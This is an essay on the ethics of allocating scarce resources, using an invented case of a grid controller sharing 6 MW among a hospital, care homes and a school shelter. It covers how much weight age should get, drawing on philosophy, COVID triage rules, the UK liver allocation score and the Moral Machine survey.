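The youngest-first principle gives priority to the people who have lived the fewest years. It resembles the fair innings view that everyone is owed a normal lifespan. Applied strictly, it would save a two-month-old before a 20-year-old, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong because the 20-year-old has a more developed personality and plans already under way.

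Parfit gives a reason to consider more than the present. Suppose many people were in agony yesterday while one person had only minor pain. Today we can spare that person a day of agony or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. Without help, he would suffer more than they would today, but no more than any of them over the two days. Similarly, if the care homes went without heating last night, their residents have a stronger claim to power tonight. A controller can account for this only if it keeps a record of earlier cuts.

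### Priority to people who can save others

In a pandemic, officials may vaccinate the workers who make the vaccine before anyone else, because those workers can save many others. This does not imply that their own lives are worth more. Deciding who is useful is hard. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, and favoured parents and churchgoers. Critics wrote that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure", referring to the American writer known for living alone in the woods. Persad and colleagues would prioritise people for their usefulness only in some public health emergencies, and only if they are hard to replace.

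### The principles applied to the three sites

The table shows how the 6 MW would be allocated under each rule in the invented case, assuming every site is either on or off for the whole evening.

| Rule | Sites powered | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all three sites | Any two, with each site having a two-in-three chance | 1.53 |
| Equal lottery for the last 2 MW | Hospital, plus care homes (50%) or school (50%) | 0.8 |
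| Lottery for the last 2 MW, weighted by lives at stake | Hospital, plus care homes (75%) or school (25%) | 0.6 |
| First come, first served, if the shelter opened last | Hospital and care homes | 0.4 |
| Most lives | Hospital and care homes (4.2 lives saved, against 3.4 with the school) | 0.4 |
| Most life-years | Hospital and school (73 years saved, against 49.8 with the care homes) | 1.2 |
| Worst off, meaning nearest to death | Probably hospital and care homes | 0.4 |
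| Worst off, meaning fewest years lived | Hospital and school | 1.2 |
| Those who can save others | Hospital; the last 2 MW is undecided | 0.4 or 1.2 |

Every rule except the full lottery gives the hospital power, so the dispute is mostly about the last 2 MW. The weighted lottery is a compromise between Taurek and his critics. *Save the Five* describes Timmerman's version, in which rescuers draw one person at random, with equal chances for everyone, and save that person's whole group. Here the care homes account for 1.2 of the 1.6 lives at stake, so they would have a 75 per cent chance of winning. The smaller group would keep a chance, but there would be 0.2 more expected deaths than if the care homes always won.

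The result for "nearest to death" is uncertain because the case gives the expected deaths at each site but not how many people are there. The average care-home resident is in more danger than the average child unless the homes hold more than three times as many people as the school. The last row depends on facts outside the case. If the shelter is looking after the children of nurses and repair crews, for example, keeping it open may save lives elsewhere.

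### How institutions mix principles

Real institutions seldom follow one principle. In his 1992 book *Local Justice*, the political theorist Jon Elster studied how they share out scarce goods. Das (2022) applies Elster's work to AI in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*. The justice is "local" because each institution makes rules for its own setting, and a rule that suits one may not suit another.

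Das identifies three common rules based on people's welfare. Homelessness services in most of the United States help those in greatest need. Some selective schools take the pupils who will do best afterwards, even if the school adds little. Battlefield triage favours those who will benefit most from treatment, so it passes over people who will recover anyway and people who are beyond help. Institutions also allocate resources by queue, lottery, quota, age and influence.

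American organ allocation uses different criteria for different organs. When Persad and colleagues described the system in 2009, it allocated kidneys mainly by waiting time, hearts largely by how sick the patient was, and lungs and livers by both of these and the patient's prognosis. The system turned each consideration into points, which made the weights easy to revise. But some well-off patients joined several waiting lists, and some transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were.

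Persad and colleagues propose a "complete lives system" that combines serving the youngest first, saving the most life-years, saving the most lives, holding a lottery and, in public health emergencies, giving priority to people who can save others. They describe it as a framework, not an algorithm, so a programmer installing it in a grid controller would still have to choose how much weight to give each principle.

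Das also warns that locally fair decisions can add up to a wider disadvantage for one group. Suppose a hospital, an ambulance service and a grid operator each give some priority to people with more years left to live. An 80-year-old could then lose out three times on the same night, even though no institution had decided that she should.

People who build allocation software often don't explain their choice of principle. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviews 75 papers on algorithms that allocate public resources to individuals. The most common criterion was vulnerability in healthcare and disaster response, and outcome after treatment in organ transplantation. Only about a third of the papers considered ethical issues when choosing the algorithm's goal.

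### Whether the rules should change as an emergency deepens

Hospitals commonly treat the sickest first in normal times and those most likely to survive first in a crisis. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, offer an economic model of this shift. They represent each person's welfare by a number, such as the chance of survival. A utilitarian planner looks at the average, and a Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, looks at the person with the lowest number. In their ventilator example, a planner combines the two:

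v = (1 − ρ) × average + ρ × lowest

Here v is the overall welfare of the group, and ρ is the weight on the worst off. The new feature is that ρ rises with v, so the planner shifts weight from the worst off to the average as things get worse. Because v also depends on ρ, the planner has to solve the equation for v. In the simplest case ρ equals v, which gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

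A policy that switches suddenly between two rules can contradict itself. Suppose one patient has a 10 per cent chance of survival, another has 50 per cent, and a single ventilator would double either chance. Officials measure welfare by the average chance in a crisis, which they define as welfare below 0.4, and by the lowest chance otherwise. If they use the average, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 0.55, which is not a crisis, so they should have used the lowest chance. If they use the lowest chance, the weaker patient gets it and welfare is 0.2, which is a crisis, so they should have used the average. Changing the weight given to each measure gradually avoids the problem.

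Echenique and colleagues then consider a whole population with the same two types of patient and enough ventilators for 60 per cent of them. In their model, the weaker patients come first if they make up less than a fifth of the total, and the stronger ones come first if the weaker share is larger. A planner can make the same switch without changing its values or adopting new rules for a crisis. Suppose the weight ρ stays at 0.45. If 10 per cent of patients are weak, treating them first scores 0.486 and treating the strong first scores 0.463. If 30 per cent are weak, the scores are 0.398 and 0.419, so the strong come first. The order changes because helping all the weak now takes more ventilators away from people who would benefit more.

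When there are too few ventilators for all the weak patients, the model always gives priority to the strong. At least one weak patient then goes without, so the lowest chance is 10 per cent whatever the planner does. Treating nine-tenths of the weak raises the "lowest" term no more than treating none. Anyone who cares about each vulnerable patient, not only the very worst off, has a reason to reject that result.

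The model rests on an axiom that if a society prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one, it must still do so when everyone's welfare shrinks in proportion. Echenique and colleagues show that the opposite axiom, in which the preference must survive when welfare grows, is equally coherent and puts more weight on the worst off in bad times. They cite Indonesia, which gave scholarships to its poorest pupils during the Asian financial crisis, when its economy shrank by more than 13 per cent. A planner can therefore change the weights consistently in either direction, but the mathematics gives no reason to choose one over the other.

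A grid controller may be able to respond to a deeper shortage without changing its weights. If the supply in the invented case fell from 6 MW to 4 MW, the controller could power either the hospital alone or the other two sites. Powering the hospital would save more lives (3.0 against 1.6) and more life-years (45 against 32.8), so the two rules that led to different choices at 6 MW would both lead to powering the hospital.

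Officials who want the weights to change should decide beforehand when and why they will change. When Hurricane Katrina cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans in 2005 and its power failed, the staff had to improvise. The first patients they evacuated were those who could walk, and the last were the critically ill.

### Why sites are harder to rank than patients

Most of these principles were developed for choosing between individuals. Esnaashari and colleagues excluded papers on allocation to departments, such as sharing beds between hospitals, so they do not cover the kind of choice a grid controller makes. The controller has only one estimate per site, so a rule that puts the hospital first would make it power even the hospital's offices before heating the care homes.

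Sites also need different amounts of power, whereas patients waiting for beds usually need one each. Powering the school saves 14 life-years per megawatt, the hospital 11.25 and the care homes 2.4. If only 4 MW were available, a controller that served sites in this order would power the school, skip the hospital because too little power remained, and then power the care homes. This would save 32.8 life-years, but powering the hospital alone would save 45. To avoid this, the controller has to compare combinations of sites.

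A water plant raises another difficulty because the people who depend on it are elsewhere. Perhaps nobody at the plant would die if it lost power, but without water the hospital might soon be unable to operate safely. The plant's value also depends on which other sites have power, since water is less useful to a hospital with no electricity in its operating theatres. The formula in the previous section adds up the harm at each site separately, so it would leave out these effects unless engineers added terms for sites that depend on one another.

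Some sites also protect things other than lives. The school in the invented case is a shelter, so cutting it off would be expected to cause deaths, but on an ordinary day its pupils would mainly lose lessons. To compare those lessons with deaths, someone has to decide how much lost schooling counts as equal to a death. Health economists do something similar for illness. Persad and colleagues cite a British measure on which a year with moderately impaired mobility counts as 0.85 of a healthy year, and they object that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year of life as much as anyone else.

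Suppose each pupil's lost day of lessons counts as one ten-thousandth of a death. Closing a school of 600 pupils for 20 days would then be as bad as the 1.2 expected deaths at the care homes. Many people would deny that any number of lost lessons could be as bad as a death. Parfit discusses a similar view, on which we should prevent one much greater harm rather than any number of much smaller ones. But if officials applied this view to even the slightest risk of death, they might have to keep schools dark all winter to make one death slightly less likely. A workable rule therefore needs either an exchange rate between lost lessons and deaths or a level of risk below which lost lessons can count.

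## Arguments for and against counting age

With 6 MW to share, a controller heats the care homes if it aims to save the most lives, or the school if it aims to save the most life-years. Whether choosing the school is fair depends on how the controller may take age into account, and there is more than one way to do so.

### Three uses of age

A rule set can use age as evidence of someone's chances of survival, as a measure of the years of life they could gain, or as a reason in itself to give them higher or lower priority.

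A doctor who thinks an 85-year-old is less likely to survive on a ventilator is using age as evidence of things she has not measured, such as the state of the patient's heart and lungs. If she could measure them, she would stop using age. A planner who saves a ten-year-old because she probably has seventy years ahead of her is using age to estimate the years she has left. A ten-year-old with a fatal illness would get no advantage from that rule. Now suppose a healthy 75-year-old and a 30-year-old with a fatal illness have the same chance of rescue, and each has about ten years left. Anyone who would save the 30-year-old because he has lived less is counting age for its own sake.

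In the load-shedding formula, age as a reason in itself belongs in the weight *w*, while age as evidence and age as a measure of years left both go into the estimated harm *h*. Officials could therefore set every weight to one, announce that the machine ignores age, and still leave old people at a disadvantage. If a 40-year-old has an 80 per cent chance of surviving on the last ventilator and an 80-year-old has a 50 per cent chance, a rule that forbids any preference for the young but ranks patients by chance of survival gives the ventilator to the 40-year-old. If the rule also counts the years each patient has left, 40 and 8, their scores change from 0.8 and 0.5 to 32 and 4.

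Using age as evidence can also favour the old. Cold is more dangerous to frail people, which is a likely reason the care homes in the invented case have three times the school's expected deaths. Old age counts in favour of helping someone if it predicts danger without help, and against if it predicts a poor result even with help.

### The life-years argument

The argument for counting years is that a rescue only postpones death, so its benefit is the time it adds, and more time is a greater benefit. The British philosopher John Harris disputed this in *The Value of Life* (1985). He argued that each of us stands to lose the rest of our life. Nobody knows how long that will be, and people who want to go on living can value it equally at 17 and at 70. A defender of counting years can answer that people do care about length, since almost any patient would choose an operation that gave her ten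 more years over one that gave her a single year.

That answer holds for one patient choosing for herself, but the argument also needs the premise that a year counts the same whoever lives it, so that ten years for one person outweigh one year for another. But women tend to outlive men and rich people tend to outlive poor people, so a planner who strictly counted years would rescue a rich woman before a poor man of the same age. Planners can reply by counting no more than, say, five years for each patient. This limit removes most of the advantage of the rich, but also most of the difference between a patient of 30 and one of 60, as Britain's liver transplant service found.

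### Fair innings

The fair innings argument, which Harris set out in the same book, is based on how many years a person has already had. It is named after a batsman's turn in cricket. Harris assumed that some span of life is reasonable and used the traditional seventy years. Any such number looks arbitrary, because life expectancy varies between countries and centuries, and turning seventy changes little of moral importance. The usual reply is that the exact number matters only for people close to that age, and a child and a ninety-year-old are both far from it.

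The next premise is that dying before the threshold is an injustice, while dying after it is only a misfortune, because the later years were a bonus. But years are a crude measure of what a person has had. A woman who spent three decades in pain or in prison may reach 70 without anything like a fair share of life. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), Alan Williams, a health economist at the University of York, addressed part of this problem by adjusting years for health, so that a year of serious illness counts as only part of a year toward the threshold. His method makes no adjustment for years that a healthy person spent in prison.

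The argument's conclusion from these premises is that people who have not had their innings come first. As an absolute rule, this would let any number of 71-year-olds die to save one person of 69. Williams avoided that by giving more weight to health gains for people who are likely to fall short of a fair innings and less to gains for people who have passed it. Because women live longer than men on average, his weights favour a man over a woman of the same age. Many people would resist this consequence, but Williams accepted it.

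Harris accepted the argument only in the rare cases where candidates differ only in how much life they have had. On his view, it would not favor the school in the invented case, because the two sites also differ in expected deaths. Williams's version could favor the school, but only if the resulting weight were above 3.

### Daniels and the prudent plan

The American philosopher Norman Daniels tried to justify age limits without comparing the worth of different people. In *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), he argued that age is unlike race or sex because people change their age. If a health service consistently gives more to the young and less to the old, everyone who lives a normal lifespan gets more when young and less when old. But some people are already old when the rule begins. An 80-year-old who loses her heating under a policy adopted last year is harmed by it without ever having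 benefited. Daniels treated fairness between generations as a separate problem, to be handled by keeping institutions stable enough for each generation to get a comparable return over its lifetime.

Daniels continued that if age groups are stages of one life, sharing between them resembles a person budgeting for her own future. On his view, a fair plan is one that prudent people would choose without knowing how old they are now. Dennis McKerlie, in *Equality Between Age-Groups* (1992), objected that inequality between people alive at the same time can be wrong even when their lifetime totals match. Treating people well at 20 would not excuse a society for keeping them in squalor when they are old. Daniels can reply that a prudent planner would never agree to squalor, because she expects to live through it, and that his planner protects the normal range of opportunities at each stage of life.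 McKerlie's objection still applies in milder cases, where the planner accepts a somewhat worse old age in return for a better youth.

Daniels's last premise is that under some kinds of scarcity the planner would move life-saving care from old age to earlier years. Suppose two plans both offer an average of 75 years, but one guarantees everyone 75 and the other gives even odds of dying at 50 or at 100. Many people would choose the guarantee, but some would gamble, and prudence alone does not show that they are wrong. Moving care to earlier years would also affect men and women unequally. Nancy Jecker, an American bioethicist, pointed out in *Age-Based Rationing and Women* (1991) that women are more likely to reach the age at which care stops.

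Daniels defended age limits only as part of a plan that covers whole lives, in a system where care withheld from the old goes to people at earlier stages of life. He did not think this argument entitled individual doctors or hospitals to turn old people away. A power company that put an age weight into its controller would be in the same position as such a hospital, unless the weight belonged to a lasting public scheme that had also protected today's care-home residents when they were young.

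### Complete lives

The complete lives system of Persad and colleagues borrows from fair innings but ranks ages differently. People between about 15 and 40 have the best chance of treatment, and the chance is lower for both small children and old people.

The argument for counting age starts from the idea that a life has a youth, a middle and an old age, and that missing most of it is worse than missing the end. An opponent can reply that a 65-year-old facing death tonight has only one life, and her earlier years are no use to her now. Persad and colleagues answer that every 65-year-old was once 25. They say it would be ageist to treat her differently because of a stereotype, but not because she has already had more years. Their reply shows that the policy can be consistent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that only present needs give people a claim to resources.

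The second premise explains why a teenager comes before a baby. Adolescents have received years of care and education, which an early death would waste. This seems to imply that a life gains value from what others have put into it, so that an expensively educated boy would outrank a neglected one of the same age. Persad and colleagues try to avoid this by counting the upbringing people are entitled to have had by a given age, whatever they actually received, so the two boys rank equally. But the baby still ranks lower because it lacks years of upbringing that nobody could yet have given it, and parents of young children are unlikely to find that explanation satisfying.

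In the invented case, the children at the shelter have 70 years left on average, so many of them are probably about ten. A complete-lives controller would give them less priority than a hall full of sixteen-year-olds. To apply the system faithfully, the operator would have to know the ages of the children who came in that evening.

### Equal worth and debts to the old

The simplest argument against counting age is that a person's claim to rescue does not shrink as she gets older. John Grimley Evans, a professor of geriatric medicine at Oxford, defended this view against Williams in the *British Medical Journal* in 1997. He argued that only the person living a life can say what it is worth, and that doctors should judge patients by their physical condition instead of their age. Treating everyone's life as equal in worth sets the age weight at one, but people who accept this still disagree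 about whom to save. Those who add up lives would heat the care homes, because more people would die there, while someone who agrees with Taurek would toss a coin.

Other arguments would give old people priority. Today's care-home residents paid for the power stations and raised the people who now run them, so leaving the residents in the cold seems ungrateful. This argument fails as a rule for individuals, because some people contributed little and an official would have to judge each person's life, as the Seattle dialysis committee did. It is stronger as a claim about generations, each of which supports the one before it. Even then, it seems harsh to put children at a disadvantage for not contributing when they have had no chance to do so.

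Respect for elderhood can also support limiting life-extending care for the old. Daniel Callahan, an American bioethicist, argued in *Setting Limits* (1987) that the proper calling of the old is to serve the young and the future. He thought that after a natural lifespan, which he put at the late seventies or early eighties, medicine should relieve suffering and stop trying to extend life.

### Confucian filial duty

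In Confucian ethics, care for one's parents is the root of all other duties. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people think they are filial when they merely feed their parents. They also feed their dogs and horses, he says, and without reverence there is no difference. A controller that let old people freeze to keep a school warm would seem to clearly violate this ethic.

One of the best-known Confucian stories is about rationing. Guo Ju, a poor man in the *Twenty-Four Filial Exemplars*, cannot feed both his mother and his small son. He decides to bury the boy alive, since he can have another child but never another mother, and finds a pot of gold while digging the grave. For centuries teachers held him up as a model. But Fang Xiaoru, a Confucian scholar of the early Ming dynasty, condemned the plan as unfilial, because a decent mother would not want her grandson killed so that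 she could eat. The modern writer Lu Xun rejected putting parents before children at all. In his 1919 essay on how to be a father, he argued that life moves forward, so the old should make sacrifices for the young.

Even readers who accept filial duty differ over whom it binds. On a narrow reading, it binds children to care for their own parents. The philosopher Ruiping Fan, in *Which Care? Whose Responsibility? And Why Family?* (2007), argues on Confucian grounds that looking after the elderly is mainly the responsibility of families. A public machine has no parents, so on this reading it has no filial duty. Mencius, writing in the fourth century BC, gives some support to a wider reading. He tells a king to treat the old of his own family as they deserve and then extend this to the old of other families, but in the same sentence he says to do this for the young too. He also praises King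 Wen for attending first to people with nobody to turn to: widows, widowers, childless old people and orphans. A controller based on that passage would rank sites by who lacks a family to take them in, so it would need to know how many of the schoolchildren could go home.

### African accounts of elderhood

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the most discussed account of age and moral status in African philosophy. In *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), he described personhood as something people achieve by taking on obligations within a community, so that newborns have hardly begun to achieve it and elders have gone furthest. He supported this by pointing out that many communities hold little ceremony when a small child dies but a great deal when an old person does.

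Kwame Gyekye of Ghana rejected the inference in *Person and Community in African Thought* (1992). He held that people are persons by nature and have dignity whether or not the community grants it. Over time they can achieve good character, though many old people never do. Anyone basing an allocation rule on Menkiti's account would also have to explain why an elder's standing should affect who gets scarce resources. An elder may deserve deference in a council, or a longer funeral, without having a stronger claim to the last hospital bed.

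Jecker brought this debate into the discussion of scarce medicine. *African Conceptions of Age-Based Moral Standing* (2020) describes a view in which moral standing rises with age, and argues that a region's values about age should fit its circumstances. Much of Africa has a young population with few old people, whereas rich countries have many old people and expensive ways of prolonging their lives. This would explain how two societies could reasonably give different weights to age. It also implies that the weights should change as a population ages, which is a problem for anyone who thinks elders deserve priority however many there are. In *Ending Midlife Bias* (2020), she criticises the habit of judging every stage of life by the concerns of midlife, such as independence and career plans. The complete lives system is open to this criticism because it gives the highest priority to people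 between 15 and 40.

### What law and official codes allow

A few official texts state directly whether a machine or a doctor may consider age. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport ministry, published twenty rules in June 2017. Rule 9 prohibits a car's software from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

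The commission wrote Rule 9 for cars, as guidance rather than law. If an operator applied it to the grid, the rule would exclude age as a reason in itself and probably the other two uses of age as well. This could harm the care homes, whose higher expected deaths presumably reflect their residents' age and frailty. A controller that had to ignore both would treat ninety-year-olds as no more at risk from cold than teenagers.

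Medical guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic was less uniform. In March 2020 Italy's society of anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors, SIAARTI, said that hospitals might have to set an age limit for intensive care, firstly because of patients' chances of survival and secondly because of the years of life that could be saved. Under Swiss guidelines from the same month, age in itself was not a criterion. Yet when no beds were left, the guidelines excluded everyone over 85, on the grounds that age predicted death from the disease. Age was thus used only as evidence of a patient's prospects, but the fixed cut-off excluded even a fit 86-year-old.

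Some US states used age only to break ties. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and Bouthillier, 2023) lists six whose guidance put the younger patient first when two patients had the same clinical priority: Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Michigan, Massachusetts, Colorado and South Carolina. This is close to the small role that Harris allowed for fair innings. The effect of a tie-break depends on how often ties occur. A scoring system that sorts patients into three broad bands will produce far more ties than one with a hundred points.

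Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled twice on triage. Nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses brought the first case because they feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive-care beds ran out. On 16 December 2021 the court held that parliament, by doing nothing to protect them, had breached the constitution's ban on disadvantaging disabled people. The ruling did not concern age, which that clause does not mention.

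Parliament responded with a law, in force from December 2022, that required doctors to allocate scarce intensive care during an epidemic only by a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. Doctors could not consider age or longer-term life expectancy where these had no bearing on that chance. Age could therefore count as evidence of short-term survival, but not as a reason in itself or as a measure of the years a patient had left.

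Emergency and intensive-care doctors then complained that the law interfered with their professional freedom. In a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published that November, the court struck down the allocation rules because the federal parliament had no power to make them. Without endorsing the use of age, the judges held that such rules were a matter for the sixteen states, so each state could adopt different ones.

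### The UK liver score

An algorithm can also disadvantage an age group even if nobody has set an age weight. Before 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Since March 2018, a national algorithm has ranked individual patients for most livers from brain-dead donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists its aims as gaining more life-years from the available livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

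The algorithm uses a Transplant Benefit Score, which according to the BMJ draws on 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as a difference between two estimates:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023 shows how the formula treats patients in two age groups who were equally ill by the standard British measure of liver disease.

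| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients score almost twice as high because the model predicts that they will die much sooner without a transplant. The younger patients' main advantage is the decades they may live after a transplant, but the model counts only the first five years. Both groups' predicted survival with a transplant is close to that limit of 1,826 days. Suppose a younger patient would live 30 years with a new liver and an older one 15. Using the waiting-list figures in the table, the younger patient would gain about 27.6 years without the limit and the older one 14.3. The limit reduces those gains to about 2.6 and 4.3 years, which puts the older patient ahead.

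PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, so it was not a judgement about the worth of old people. The limit still had large effects. In the Edinburgh modelling, some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while they were still too well to qualify for the waiting list, but many younger patients had to become dangerously ill first. The American and continental European scores used for comparison favoured neither age group.

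Criticism grew from 2023, when Attia, Rowe and Harrison called for more transparency about the score in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in the *Lancet*. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues wrote that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they became. TechInformed cited a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. The patient organisations asked for a review of the age weighting and for quality of life to be taken into account, because people who survive a long wait may be too ill to work or sleep.

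The health service replied, in agediscrimination.info's paraphrase, that it makes hard choices to save as many lives as possible. This is a serious argument, because a younger patient who can survive two more years may get a later liver, so giving this one to the person who would die within months can save both. Death rates on the waiting list evened out across the age groups, and short-term deaths fell. The longer-term results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* found that between 6 and 12 per cent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. Some of those years fell during the pandemic, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

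A review committee has since recommended changes. In its *NLOS* response of September 2025, PSC Support welcomed a simpler score based on need, a way for patients to appeal, and a draft recommendation that the revised scheme should not use age "as an unadjusted variable". PSC Support represents people with a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, so its members have a direct interest in the result. It also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had never reached the live system. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of that year that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter. Meanwhile, the existing scheme remained in use under the allocation policy that took effect in October 2025.

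A time limit could give a grid controller the same kind of hidden preference. In the invented case, suppose the controller counts the years that each rescue adds, but only up to a limit of T years. Heating the care homes saves 1.2 lives with 4 years each, or 4.8 years, once T is at least 4. Heating the school saves 0.4 × T years until T reaches 70. The totals are equal when T is 12. A five-year limit, like the liver score's, favors the care homes by 4.8 years to 2, while a twenty-year limit favors the school by 8 to 4.8. An engineer who picked the limit because the data ended there would have unknowingly chosen between the old and the young.

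### Ventilator rules with and without age

Researchers can test whether age is useful even as evidence. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators in a New York hospital system in the spring of 2020. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, but 543 of these patients died. Because every patient had received a ventilator, the researchers knew who survived with one and could simulate a shortage to see whom different rules would have turned away.

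The researchers wanted rules that doctors could read and the public could debate, so they restricted the computer to decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions. The computer searched for trees that kept deaths low and discouraged long ventilator use. One tree used only the SOFA score, a standard measure of how badly a patient's organs are failing. When ventilators ran short, it excluded patients who scored 11 or more at the start and those who scored 10 or more when doctors reassessed them after two days and again after five.

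With 180 ventilators, and a 99 per cent chance of death for anyone refused one, this tree led to 574.1 deaths on average, compared with 582.9 under New York State's official guidelines and 585.3 under first come, first served. Compared with the guidelines, the tree cut the deaths caused by the shortage from about 40 to about 31. The guidelines did surprisingly badly at the first decision. More than 40 per cent of the people refused a ventilator at that point would have survived with one, compared with 32.7 per cent if doctors had chosen at random.

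Grand-Clément and colleagues then let the computer use age as well, and the resulting tree led to more deaths than the tree without age. A tree with other illnesses and personal details added did about as well as the SOFA score alone. The survivors were significantly younger than those who died, so these results do not show that age is irrelevant to survival. One explanation the researchers offer is that dividing 807 patients by age as well as organ failure leaves few in each group, which makes the estimates less reliable. Another is that age may add little once doctors know how well the organs are working. A larger set of records or a different disease might give a different result.

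For these patients, at least, a ban on using age would have caused no extra deaths, because doctors had the SOFA score, which measured risk better than age did. A grid operator usually has no equivalent. It might know that a building is a care home and roughly how old its residents are, but not which of them can walk, who depends on electrical equipment or how warm the rooms are. Until someone collects those facts, the operator has to either use age as a rough guide to who is in danger or leave that danger out of its estimates.

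## What surveys show about valuing the old and the young

Moral arguments don't settle how much weight a controller should give to age, so the people who write its rules may want to know what the public would choose. Researchers have asked millions of people to choose between saving the old and saving the young, mostly in imagined car crashes and hospital shortages. Most respondents favour the young when both groups face the same danger, but many favour the old when the old are in more danger. Some would rather not choose by age.

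### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. In each session, a visitor saw drawings of 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

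The computer built each group from a cast of 20 characters, including a baby in a pushchair, an elderly woman, a doctor, a criminal and a cat. It varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters: whether they were people or pets, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. Each session included two dilemmas focused on each of these six factors and one that was entirely random. The other three factors changed at random in every dilemma: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether that group was in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Together, the nine factors gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

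Awad and colleagues explain in the supplement to their paper that each age dilemma had the same number of people on both sides, and that the computer matched each person with someone of the same sex on the other side. A boy might face a man or an elderly man, and a man might face an elderly man. "Young" therefore meant only the younger of the two, who was sometimes an adult rather than a child.

Because the computer varied the factors at random, the researchers could measure each factor's effect by comparing how often visitors spared characters with and without it, averaged over all the other factors. The younger group's probability of being spared was 0.49 higher than the older group's. One group always lived and the other always died, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. Only the preferences for people over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones were comparably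 strong. In the random dilemmas, visitors spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult. They spared the elderly less often than any other human character except the criminal.

The figure of 0.49 is not an age weight, because it doesn't measure how much more people value a child's life than an old person's. When both sides have equal numbers, someone who values the child's life slightly more will spare the child every time, and so will someone who values it a hundred times more. The break-even weight in the invented case is 3, so those two people would give the controller opposite orders.

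The size of the figure also depends on how the researchers paired the characters. Every age dilemma was a choice between younger and older people. Awad and colleagues note that adding an equal number of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would roughly halve the effect without any change in people's opinions.

### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, the researchers calculated all nine preferences for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They converted these to standardised scores so that a preference with a wide spread would not outweigh the others. A computer then treated each country as its own cluster, merged the two most similar clusters, and repeated this until only one remained. The resulting tree had three large branches near the top.

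The researchers grouped countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, France and some former French territories. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one.

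The cluster names fit only loosely. When Awad and colleagues divided the tree into nine smaller clusters, Vietnam and Tunisia were grouped with Britain and the United States, and Brazil with Poland and Russia. They compared these clusters with the cultural groups on a well-known map based on the World Values Survey. About 59 per cent of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, far more than random sorting would produce, but there were many exceptions.

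Every country showed a clear preference for sparing the young, but the standardised scores are easy to misread as showing that Eastern countries favour the old. A standardised score measures how far a country is from the average of all the countries. If the average preference for the young were 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.04, a country at 0.41 would score −2. That looks like a strong preference for the old, although its people would spare the younger group about 70 per cent of the time. The actual values, which Awad and colleagues plot in the supplement, run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to sparing the younger group in 70 to 80 per cent of choices.

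In the same plots, countries with a stronger preference for saving the young also tended to have a stronger preference for saving the larger number, with a correlation of 0.65. Careless clicking seems an unlikely explanation. It should weaken every preference, including the one for people over pets, but that preference had almost no correlation with the one for the young. The correlation makes the clusters harder to apply to the invented power shortage, where saving the young conflicts with saving the larger number. We can't tell from a country's strong preference for the young which building its people would heat.

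### Individualism and respect for elders

Awad and colleagues also compared the preferences with a standard measure of individualism, the degree to which a culture emphasises each person's distinct value rather than group membership. People in more individualistic countries more strongly preferred saving the larger number and saving the young. The correlations were moderate, between 0.4 and 0.5, so other factors account for most of the variation between countries. The researchers relate the result on age to the view in collectivist cultures that older members of the community are owed respect. They say the split may be an obstacle to a universal machine ethics, but they do not claim to have found its cause.

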